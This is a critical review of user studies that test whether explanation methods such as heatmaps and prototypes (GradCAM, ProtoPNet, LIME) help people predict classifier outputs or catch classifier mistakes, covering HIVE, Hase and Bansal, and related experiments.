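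People may also have had good reason to expect the model to be right. The models in these studies classify between 67% and 82% of images correctly in normal use. In eight of the nine rows of the *HIVE* table, participants accepted a smaller share of the predictions than the model would normally get right. Suppose someone believes, accurately, that ProtoPNet is right 80% of the time. The odds that a prediction is right are then four to one, so they should reject it only if their impression of it is at least four times as likely for a wrong prediction as for a right one. With a sensitivity of 0.53, such impressions are very rare, and someone following the best policy would accept about 99% of the wrong predictions. The actual participants were much more sceptical and accepted 54%. Their tendency to accept predictions was a mistake only because the researchers had designed the study so that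 half of the predictions were wrong.

Trust in machines could go beyond such a reasonable expectation. In Pafla and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the AI more made more mistakes (the correlation between trust and performance was −0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people who trusted it more would be expected to accept more wrong answers. But participants rated their trust at the end, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task went. A direct test would be to present the same predictions as a person's work, which neither study did.

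Pafla and colleagues describe another kind of confirmation bias, "explanation confirmation bias", which means judging an explanation by whether it looks as one expected, for example whether it highlights the words one would have highlighted. They noticed that they had done this themselves when checking their heatmaps. Because this bias is about the explanation, someone could have it without believing the prediction.

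Finally, the wrong predictions may have been convincing. When a good model gets a bird wrong, it usually picks a species that looks similar, and the explanation looks similar too. On the bird photographs, the hottest point of the GradCAM heatmap was on the bird for 92% of correct predictions and 83% of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a heatmap that lands on the bird gives almost no reason to believe the prediction. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap covered the object, so they can't have relied on this alone. But if they expected wrong predictions to look obviously wrong, they would have set their cutoff too low for the errors they saw. Participants who see only one prediction can't tell that the explanation for another species would have looked just as good, so Kim and colleagues also asked people to choose between four predictions.

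## Four options and no class names: the HIVE distinction task

In the distinction task, participants see one photograph and four possible predictions for it, each with its own explanation, and pick the prediction they think is correct. This is the main task in the version of *HIVE* that Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2022. Participants can't accept every prediction, because choosing one means rejecting the other three.

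For a bird photograph with GradCAM heatmaps, the procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers run the classifier on the photograph and rank the classes by score.
2. If the top class is correct, they take the four highest-ranked classes. If it is wrong, they take the top three and add the true class.
3. They generate a heatmap for each of the four classes and colour all four on one scale, so that a given shade of red stands for the same value in each.
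4. They shuffle the heatmaps and number the classes instead of naming them.
5. The participant picks the heatmap for the correct class, and also the heatmap for the class they think the model chose.

The BagNet studies follow the same steps. In both, each participant sees ten photographs, five of which the model classified correctly.

ProtoPNet explanations take much longer to study, so participants see only four photographs, all of which the model classified correctly. They rate the prototypes as in the agreement task and then pick the correct species. The ProtoTree task uses ten photographs, which the model also classified correctly. Participants take over the last two steps of the decision tree, judging whether each prototype is present in the photograph, and their two answers lead to one of four species.

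As in the agreement task, each study had 50 participants. In the instructions reproduced in their preprint, Kim and colleagues told participants in the ProtoPNet task that random guessing would score 25% and promised a reward for doing better.

### Why four options, numbers and birds

Kim and colleagues argue that explanations are of little practical use for making decisions if they are convincing even when the prediction is wrong. They therefore test whether people can tell the explanation for a correct prediction from explanations for wrong ones. They measure choices because earlier research suggests that people's own reports of trust may be unreliable. They settled on four options because ProtoPNet calculates evidence for all 200 bird species, and they thought it unrealistic to ask anyone to examine 200 explanations.

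HIVE uses birds because the task has to be hard enough to make people rely on the explanations instead of prior knowledge, and most people can't name many species. It hides the class names for the same reason, since even someone who knows nothing about birds could match a photograph to "red-winged blackbird". A name might also lead people to favour heatmaps that neatly cover the named object.

### The results

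The table gives the percentage of photographs for which participants found the true class and the percentage for which they found the model's choice. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the model's top prediction. In two of the ImageNet studies, participants also saw the photograph's true label.

| Photographs and explanation | True class, model right | True class, model wrong | Model's choice, model right | Model's choice, model wrong |
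|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 54.5 | – | – | – |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 33.8 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 51.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| ImageNet, GradCAM, true label shown | 49.2 | 27.2 | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4 | 26.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| ImageNet, BagNet, true label shown | 34.8 | 27.2 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

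When the model was right about a bird, participants found the true class more often than chance with all four methods. ProtoTree's 33.8% is still poor. Participants had to get two yes-or-no judgements right, and someone who gets each right 58% of the time would score about 34%.

When the model was wrong, participants scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Judging by the reported standard deviations, BagNet's 32.0% on birds is the only one of the six scores for wrong predictions that differs significantly from 25%. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations for correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing than those for wrong ones. They conclude that none of the four methods yet reliably helps people make decisions.

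As in the agreement task, participants had no clear advantage with familiar subject matter. When the model was right, they did better on birds than on ImageNet with both GradCAM and BagNet.

### Picking the strongest heatmap

A simpler possible reason for the gap between right and wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss, is that participants tended to pick the model's choice. That choice is the true class only when the model is right, so someone who always picks it scores 100% on the photographs the model gets right and 0% on those it gets wrong, without judging whether any prediction is correct.

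Participants could find BagNet's choice by looking for the heatmap with the most red and the least blue, because BagNet predicts the class with the most total evidence. GradCAM heatmaps probably also tend to look stronger for higher-scoring classes when all four share a colour scale.

The GradCAM results on birds fit this strategy fairly well. When the model was right, participants did about equally well on both questions. When it was wrong, they still identified its choice 53.6% of the time, but the true class only 26.4% of the time. If they had all given the same answer to both questions and spread their other answers evenly over the other three options, they would have identified the true class only 15.5% of the time. So some must have answered the two questions differently, or the heatmap for the true class must have stood out from the remaining two.

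The shared colour scale may also explain why GradCAM did so well here after doing so badly in the agreement task, where participants could hardly tell right bird predictions from wrong ones. In that task, the researchers coloured each heatmap on its own scale, so weak evidence could look as red as strong evidence. A common scale lets participants compare the strength of the evidence across the four heatmaps.

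Participants who saw BagNet's heatmaps were surprisingly bad at finding the strongest one. Kim and colleagues infer that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people and may not suit tasks where people have to tell classes apart.

The ranking of the two methods also reversed between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, where the researchers coloured the ImageNet heatmaps on a scale covering all 1,000 classes, participants found the true class 27.8% of the time with GradCAM and 42.0% with BagNet. In the published version, the averages over right and wrong predictions are 40.6% for GradCAM and 32.2% for BagNet. The colour scale, a detail most readers would skip over, may have decided which method came out ahead, but there may be other reasons, and it isn't obvious why changing the scale would help one method and hurt the other.

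### Why the model's mistakes are so hard to find

In the heatmap studies, participants see the same photograph four times with different colouring and know nothing about the four classes. Suppose the model has mistaken a Lincoln's sparrow for a song sparrow, and the heatmaps for both species mark the breast. A birdwatcher who knew which heatmap belonged to which species might notice that the streaks are too fine for a song sparrow. But the heatmaps are labelled only "Class 2" and "Class 3", so even an expert can't use that knowledge.

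An accurate explanation may point participants to the wrong answer. If the model found more evidence for "song sparrow", a faithful heatmap for "song sparrow" should look stronger than the one for the true species. So a score near 25% on wrong predictions may only mean that people need to know something about the classes to spot a mistake, and the researchers deliberately removed that knowledge. It is not good evidence that the heatmaps misrepresent the model.

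Example photographs could have replaced some of the information lost by removing the class names. Kim and colleagues added them to some of the agreement studies, where they improved accuracy, but to none of the six distinction studies with heatmaps.

### Adding the true label

Kim and colleagues normally withheld the true label because real users don't have it. In two ImageNet studies, they told participants what the photograph showed, for example a teapot, because ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, which can make it unclear which class counts as correct. The four heatmaps must still have been unnamed, because participants could otherwise have picked the one named "teapot" and scored close to 100%.

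They report that the true label reduced accuracy slightly. When the model was right, the score for finding the true class fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Across both questions and both kinds of prediction, six of the eight scores fell, one stayed the same and one rose. The standard error of the GradCAM difference is nearly six points, so the two-point drop could easily be due to chance.

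Kim and colleagues suggest that the label makes people prefer heatmaps that cover the named object well, which might be a poor guide to the answer. Their measurements in the *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* only partly fit this. On ImageNet photographs that the model got wrong, the hottest point of the heatmap was on the object 91% of the time for the true class and 82% for the class the model chose. Looking for the object should therefore have helped participants slightly in finding the true class, but misled them about the model's choice.

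The preprint had very different results. Showing class labels raised the GradCAM score from 27.8% to 45.4% and lowered the BagNet score from 42.0% to 32.0%. At the time, Kim and colleagues thought GradCAM heatmaps became more intuitive once people knew what to look for. The preprint's description suggests that the four options had names in this version, but if so, 32.0% would be a surprisingly low score for photographs of mostly familiar objects.

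The published version contains no comparison between named and numbered options, so we can't know from it how many points participants would have gained from seeing the predicted labels. Hiding the labels was meant to prevent that gain.

### Matching birds by eye

As in the agreement task, ProtoPNet participants see the photographs the prototypes came from, so they may simply pick the species that looks most like the bird in front of them.

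Participants again rated similarity higher for the species they picked (2.9 out of 4 on average) than for those they rejected (2.1). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood how the model reasons. But someone who chose a species by its general appearance would probably also rate its prototypes as more similar.

Participants' ratings did not clearly follow the model's ranking of the prototypes either. The rank correlation was not significant (*p* = 0.49), but the reported figures fit a comparison of only ten ranks, which would detect only strong agreement. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) asked people directly whether prototypes and the regions they matched showed similar things. For ProtoPNet, people said yes about 40% of the time. If most matches look wrong to people, the matches alone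 are unlikely to explain how participants in *HIVE* found the right species more than half the time.

To find out, the researchers could have given one group the source photographs without marked regions. Ramaswamy and colleagues came close to such a test with a different kind of model in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022). They adapted *HIVE* for models that classify scenes, such as kitchens and bathrooms. Their 125 participants saw a photograph and explanations for four classes, and had to work out which class the model predicted.

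Three groups saw explanations made of concepts, such as "bed" or "stove", each with a weight for each class. They ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the interface calculated a score for each class from their ticks. The fourth group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Model's choice found (%) | Concepts recognised (%) | Median seconds per photograph |
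|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8 | 71.7 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 63.2 | 61.0 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 63.6 | 56.8 | 46.2 |
| Example photographs | 60.0 | – | 11.6 |

People who only compared photographs did almost as well as those with concepts, and they were faster. With about 30 people per group, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The figures for the concept groups are also not quite participants' own answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues took each person's answer to be the class that scored highest based on their ticks. They used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the model's choice, so the errors came from people missing concepts or ticking ones that weren't there.

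Scenes may be easier to match by eye than birds, so the 60.0% doesn't carry over to ProtoPNet. But it shows that 25% can be much too low a standard when an explanation includes photographs of the class.

### What a comparison with chance leaves out

Kim and colleagues again compare scores with chance, because with the class names hidden, a group without explanations could only guess. Chance is a better baseline here than in the agreement task, since someone who sees only a photograph and four shuffled numbers will average 25%, whatever their habits. A score of 71.2% therefore shows that something in the display helped.

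The distinction task doesn't show what helped people find the right class. A useful control for the heatmaps would replace each of the four with a plain square of its average redness. If people found the right class equally often with the squares, the location of the red areas would have added nothing. Kim and colleagues didn't run this control, and neither hiding the class names nor balancing the errors can replace it.

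The task also differs from ordinary use. Kim and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where a model suggests one decision and explains it. Users would not normally see explanations for three classes the model rejected. A program could show its four best guesses, but it could not guarantee that the correct class was among them. The researchers could guarantee this for wrong predictions only because they knew the answer. The distinction score therefore does not estimate how often an explanation would help a user catch a mistake.

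Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from real-world use and that 50 participants per study is a small sample, which they attribute to wanting to test four methods. Money was apparently not the main obstacle, since the GradCAM distinction study cost only $70. They say study design and interface development take more time, effort and expertise. Each study also used only ten sets of photographs, with five people per set, so the ProtoPNet result is based on 40 bird photographs.

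According to the HIVE paper, participants would ideally be experts or end users, such as bird experts who have to choose between explanation methods. But bird experts could recognise many of the species in ProtoPNet's photographs, which would bring back the problem of prior knowledge. Lay participants reduce this problem, but their results may not hold for the people who would use the system.

### Later versions of the task

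Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for testing only two prototype methods on one dataset and asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The second complaint applies to the similarity ratings but not to the distinction score, which comes from a simple choice. They also object that the researchers judged prototypes by class even though participants had no reason to know 200 bird species. But that was deliberate, because *HIVE* was meant to test what people could do without such knowledge.

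Their strongest criticism is that *HIVE* showed ProtoPNet's prototypes sorted by class, in random order and without scores, so participants couldn't follow the model's actual calculation.

Davoodi and colleagues therefore designed a new task. They kept only photographs for which the ten most strongly activated prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Participants saw these prototypes in a single list, from strongest to weakest, each with a class number and its strength relative to the top prototype. They then guessed which class the model had chosen.

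This is closer to how the model works, but people could solve it without looking at the pictures by adding up the strengths for each class number and choosing the largest total. The selection of photographs also hides a weakness of some models. For ProtoPool, another prototype method, the top ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of the decisions on birds, so the task covers a small and unusually simple part of what the model does.

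They left out ProtoTree, partly because they considered the *HIVE* tests adequate for it and believed that *HIVE* had found its tree structure interpretable. Participants did understand a practice tree about fruit, but they did poorly on the birds, with 33.8% accuracy.

More recent studies have reduced the choice to two options. *EPIC* (2025) introduces a way to explain existing classifiers with prototypes. Participants saw a photograph and explanations for the model's top two classes, and did better than chance at saying which class the model had chosen. In a separate study of confidence, participants had trouble recognising incorrect predictions, much as in *HIVE*.

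*ProDG* (2026) reports a similar test with generated prototypes. Participants picked which of two explanations better matched a photograph, but one of the explanations came from randomly selected classes. This is easier than the comparison in *EPIC*. If the photograph shows a dog and the random explanation is about trucks, participants only need to recognise a dog. The study's bird photographs are a better test, although two random species may still look very different.

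*DisParQ* (2026) drops classes from the question. Its 120 participants saw images of a concept the model had learned, next to a new photograph with four lettered regions. They had to pick the region where the model located that concept. Knowing the name of a species helps little with this. Matching by eye makes the ProtoPNet score hard to interpret, but it is what this task is supposed to measure. A correct answer shows that a person can recognise the concept as the model does, but not that they can tell which class the model will predict or whether it will be right.

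*Tell me why* (2025) says protocols like *HIVE* are not applicable to its classifier, and instead tests whether people see a consistent concept in each prototype. For clinical use, however, it recommends a study that combines such protocols with measures of how clinicians work.

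## Predicting the model's output when half its answers are wrong

*HIVE* hides the class names to stop participants from using what they know about the subject. Researchers can also leave the names in place, ask participants to predict the model's output instead of the right answer, and choose test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. Hase and Bansal did this with two kinds of task.

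Hase and Bansal used two tests, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output for it and an edited version of the input, then predict the output for the edited version. For example, they learn that the model classified a film review as positive and predict whether it would still do so after a few words change. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that participants edit the input themselves, aiming to change the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits because this is easier to do on a large scale.

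### The procedure and its four controls

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and retested ten with new material and a new explanation method, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. In some tests, a classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the others, a classifier used people's personal details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

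The forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They go back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. Participants first predict the model's outputs for the edited inputs without explanations. They then predict them again after seeing an explanation of the model's output for each original input.

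Several controls distinguish these tests from earlier ones. Participants never see an explanation of an output they have to predict, so the explanation can't reveal it. The round without explanations provides a baseline. The model's correct and incorrect predictions are equally common for both classes. In the counterfactual test, the edit changes the model's output half the time, so always repeating the original output scores 50%. The screening test checked that participants understood this balance.

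Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs might look very good, because people would answer only when an explanation applied.

### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, which gives each word or personal detail a weight
- Anchor, which gives a rule, such as "contains the word 'bittersweet'", under which the model's prediction is very likely to stay the same
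- Prototype, which shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small edits that ends with a different prediction
- Composite, which combines the other four

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before explanations and the change in percentage points afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals. The two middle columns split the answers by material, and the last two split the same answers by task.

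| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
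| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant: LIME on income records (*p* = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (*p* = .032). No method clearly helped with film reviews. LIME may do better on income records because every record has the same details, such as education, so a weight learned from one is useful for the next, whereas most words in one film review don't appear in the next.

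Both positive results are weak evidence of an effect. Even if explanations had no effect, about one of the table's 20 comparisons would be expected to reach *p* < .05. If the ten comparisons by material are independent, there is a 13% chance that at least one would reach *p* = .014 or lower by luck. For the ten comparisons by task, the chance that at least one would reach *p* = .032 or lower is 28%.

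The intervals are also too wide to rule out useful effects. LIME could have lowered accuracy on film reviews by nearly nine points or raised it by more than ten. The true uncertainty is probably even larger. Each of the ten combinations of method and material had only about four tests. Hase and Bansal estimated the intervals by resampling participants and test items, which tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are so few participants.

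Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, raise another problem. Everyone did the round without explanations first, so they may have improved because they had seen the items before. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. In the forward test, accuracy fell with three of the five methods, so practice can't have helped much unless the explanations did harm. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five, by six points on average. This could be due to practice, or explanations could help more when people see them next to the input, as Hase and Bansal suggest. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some found this difficult.

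An explanation can be accurate and still not cover an edit to the review. The model called the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights. The edit left both words alone, and the output stayed positive. Participants with LIME or Prototype explanations gave five correct answers out of six, compared with three out of six before. For another review, Anchor's rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edit replaced it with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. The output changed to negative, and only seven of 13 answers across all methods were correct.

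### Ratings and confidence

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest ratings overall, although Composite did not clearly improve accuracy.

In the counterfactual test, a participant's rating of an explanation did not predict whether their answer would be correct. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on income records. A modest relationship is still possible, but researchers can't use ratings in place of a test of what people can predict.

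People can also become more confident without becoming much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers the language model GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, then had them predict its answer to a related one. When the volunteers also saw the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain, about 14 answers in 700, could easily be due to chance.

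The same study illustrates why balancing matters in counterfactual tests. When the second question differed from the first only in a word, such as "some" instead of "all", participants predicted 82% of the answers correctly before seeing any explanation. Hong and Roth report that many participants succeeded by predicting the same answer again. Participants could also use general knowledge. Someone who knows that some birds fly can guess that GPT-4 will say so.

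### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each group of participants only one kind of explanation. They used three pairs of classes:

- huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal
- leaves from two plant families, chosen because their shapes do not distinguish them
- kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier often confuses

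The study collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk but excluded more than a third, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. This left 242 people for huskies and wolves, 240 for leaves and 241 for foxes. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no heatmaps, one saw uninformative heatmaps, and six saw heatmaps from different explanation methods.

Each participant completed three sessions. In each, they studied five photographs with the model's predictions and, depending on the group, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They could look back at the five examples, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The researchers never showed the true labels. They left heatmaps out of the test phase to prevent label leakage, although real users would normally have the explanation in front of them.

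The usefulness score, which Colin and colleagues call Utility, is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps. A score of 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions. Without heatmaps, participants averaged 61.6% on huskies and wolves, 75.2% on leaves and 59.9% on foxes. Bold marks scores significantly above those of the group without heatmaps.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
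|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Testing participants on equal numbers of right and wrong answers works especially well for huskies and wolves. A participant who judges by the animal predicts about half of the model's outputs correctly, while one who notices that the model uses the background can predict nearly all of them. A high score is therefore good evidence that the participant has found the model's rule. Participants using GradCAM scored about 85% in the second and third sessions.

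The leaf results are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues write that they did not explicitly control for prior knowledge here, because they did not expect ordinary participants to know botany, but in their appendix they describe balancing as part of the general design. If the model was usually right about the leaves, people could predict its output by learning to tell the two families apart. A heatmap that marks the veins might help them do this even if they learned nothing specific to the model from it.

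None of the methods helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image the model uses but not which features it detects there, so they help little when both classes have similar features in the same places. To test this, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The scores for foxes ranged from 0.378 to 0.410. They propose that heatmaps may stop being useful above some similarity threshold. But Integrated Gradients did help with leaves, where its score was 0.411. Perhaps the model's mistakes on foxes don't follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

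Fel (2024) later summed up such results in *Sparks of Explainability*, writing that heatmaps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

### What the uninformative heatmap controls for

A heatmap might improve people's predictions just by making the task more interesting, so they study the examples more carefully. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave one group heatmaps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each photograph and were made without using the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay more attention, these should have worked as well as the real ones.

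On the huskies and wolves task, participants shown uninformative heatmaps scored 0.95, while those shown GradCAM scored 1.34. Extra attention is therefore unlikely to explain GradCAM's success on that task. It is harder to rule out as an explanation for smaller gains, such as on leaves, where participants scored 1.10 with GradCAM and 1.02 with uninformative heatmaps.

Colin and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The uninformative heatmaps lowered average accuracy by only three points on huskies and wolves and by four on foxes, and they raised it slightly on leaves. With 30 people per group, the drops could easily be chance.

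Such heatmaps may also have pointed participants away from the right rule, because the most eye-catching part of a husky photograph is usually the husky, while this classifier relies on the background. That would exaggerate the advantage of the real heatmaps over them. The group without heatmaps doesn't have this problem, so it is useful to have both controls.

### The same test with other participants

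Because each participant sees only one kind of explanation, researchers can add new methods later and compare them with the old results. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) did this in *CRAFT* with a method that shows people image fragments representing the visual concepts a model uses. The method scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves, 1.15 on leaves and 0.87 on foxes. Their baseline scores are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so they apparently did not test a new group without explanations.

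This is risky, because baselines can vary a lot between studies. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using adapted datasets and 465 people from Prolific, another recruitment website. Without explanations, participants averaged 86% on foxes, compared with 60% in the original study. If half of the model's predictions had been wrong, they would have had to foresee most of its mistakes. It seems more likely that the model was right more than half the time and that recognising the fox was often enough. CRAFT, which had scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves, scored 0.89 in this study.

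The baseline also limits how high the usefulness score can go. With a baseline of 60%, a perfect group scores 1.67. Geng and colleagues replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. Their baseline for these images was 89%, so the maximum score was 1.12. Their own method scored 1.10, but they report a significant advantage only over two other explanation methods, not over the group without explanations. On huskies and wolves, their method scored 1.25 and was significantly better than no explanation.

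### What balanced errors leave in place

Balancing the model's right and wrong answers stops participants from doing well by always naming the true label, but knowledge of the subject can still help them. In a two-class task, someone who knows the true label can predict the model's output by judging whether the model will get the item right. In Hase and Bansal's study, the model labelled a positive review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys" as negative. A participant who suspects that the word "cynical" will mislead a classifier can predict this without an explanation. In later multiple-choice tests, people could often guess which mistakes a model would make.

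Suppose a participant expects 60% of the model's mistakes, but also expects a mistake on 30% of the items the model gets right. They then correctly predict 60% of the wrong outputs and 70% of the right ones, or 65% overall, since half the outputs are wrong. Hase and Bansal's participants scored close to this before seeing explanations.

The balance in the counterfactual test has a similar limitation. It prevents people from scoring above 50% by always repeating the original output, but they can still judge for themselves whether the edited sentence sounds positive. If the model usually agrees with them, they will score above 50%.

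When half the answers are wrong, participants also see a much less accurate model than they would in practice. Hase and Bansal's main classifiers were right 81% of the time on film reviews and 83% on income records. As in Nguyen and colleagues' study of dog breeds, the share of wrong answers can change whether an explanation seems to help. Suppose an explanation raises the share of mistakes that people predict from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of correct outputs they predict from 80% to 75%. On a balanced test, their score rises from 60% to 67.5%. With a model that is right 83% of the time, it falls slightly, from 73.2% to 72.5%.

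Researchers can make this adjustment if they report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs, but Hase and Bansal give only combined scores. Even separate scores would not show how people behave with a model that is usually right. Participants who have just learned that half of the model's predictions are wrong have good reason to look for mistakes, and they might look less hard if the model failed only one time in six.

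## How far intuition alone goes in multiple-choice tests

In Hase and Bansal's tests, the model was wrong half the time. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only photographs that a classifier had mislabeled, and told participants so. Participants therefore couldn't guess the classifier's answer by naming the true label, but they could still use their intuition about which mistakes a classifier is likely to make.

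### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

Shen and Huang trained an ImageNet classifier that was right 79% of the time and drew a random sample of the photographs it mislabelled. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph with its true label and had to pick the label the classifier had given it. The five options were the classifier's label and four random ImageNet classes, so blind guessing would score 20%.

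Some participants also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, one from GradCAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation. Across two experiments, 150 people took part. In the first, 100 photographs came with heatmaps and another 100 came without, and most of the 45 participants saw some of each. In the second, 42 people saw 200 new photographs with heatmaps and 63 others saw the same photographs without them.

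The researchers sorted the classifier's mistakes into five types by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Likely reason for the mistake | Exp. 1, no heatmaps | Exp. 1, heatmaps | Exp. 2, no heatmaps | Exp. 2, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 87 | 71 | 84 | 66 |
| Classifier used only part of the object | 76 | 77 | 52 | 57 |
| Classifier labelled another object in the photograph | 77 | 83 | 71 | 74 |
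| Classifier relied on the setting | 75 | 54 | 59 | 41 |
| True label in the dataset may be wrong | 78 | 71 | 77 | 67 |
| All photographs | 81 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Without any explanation, participants guessed the classifier's mistake about three quarters of the time. They did best when the two classes looked alike, which was true of more than half the photographs in the second experiment.

It takes very little knowledge to score this well. Suppose the classifier has mistaken a malamute for an Eskimo dog. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about 60% of the time none of the four random options will be a dog. Someone who can't tell one breed from another, but expects a classifier to confuse dogs with other dogs, would then pick the only dog on the list. If they guess among the dogs when there are several, they will score about 79% on such questions.

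Shen and Huang could have made the options harder by taking them from the classes the classifier ranked highest, as Kim and colleagues did in *HIVE*. The list for the malamute would then probably have contained several similar dogs.

The scores with heatmaps are eight to ten points lower than those without, though still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

It is less certain that the heatmaps caused this drop. In the first experiment, the photographs without heatmaps happened to include more look-alikes (47, compared with 28). If they had contained the same mix of mistakes as the photographs with heatmaps, the gap would have been about six points instead of eight. The second experiment avoided this problem by using the same photographs for both groups, but its significance test does not account for differences between the people in each group. A few careless workers in the heatmap group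 could have lowered its score. Still, some harm seems likely, because scores were lower with heatmaps in both experiments and the experiments have different weaknesses.

Almost all of the drop in the second experiment came from the look-alikes. Perhaps the heatmaps led participants to reject the obvious answer when they would otherwise have picked it. When the classifier had labelled another object or used only part of an object, participants did slightly better with heatmaps in both experiments. These gains were not statistically significant, but these are the cases where knowing which part of the image the classifier used would help most.

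### Predicting what activates a single unit

People have much less basis for guessing when the question is about a small part of a network. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, contains roughly seven thousand units. Each unit responds strongly to some images and weakly to others, and the strength of its response is called its activation. One unit may respond to stripes and another to dogs' faces, but the units have no labels saying what they respond to.

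To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often look at the photographs that activate it most. They can also use feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. The resulting synthetic image is supposed to isolate what the unit detects.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants picked the one they thought would activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence and then learned the right answer.

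The researchers ran the task with photographs as reference images, with synthetic reference images, and with no reference images. Ten people who knew about image networks did all three versions for 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The version without reference images measures prior intuition because participants know nothing about the specific unit and can use only a general idea of what networks respond to, such as clear objects or bright colours.

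Intuition was almost no help in this study. A photograph that strongly activates one unit may hardly activate another, so no photograph looks like the right answer regardless of the unit. Participants also scored close to chance on the trials without reference images even when some of these came after the other trials, by which point they had received a lot of feedback. The reference images therefore account for most of the 42 points above chance with photographs and the 32 points with synthetic images.

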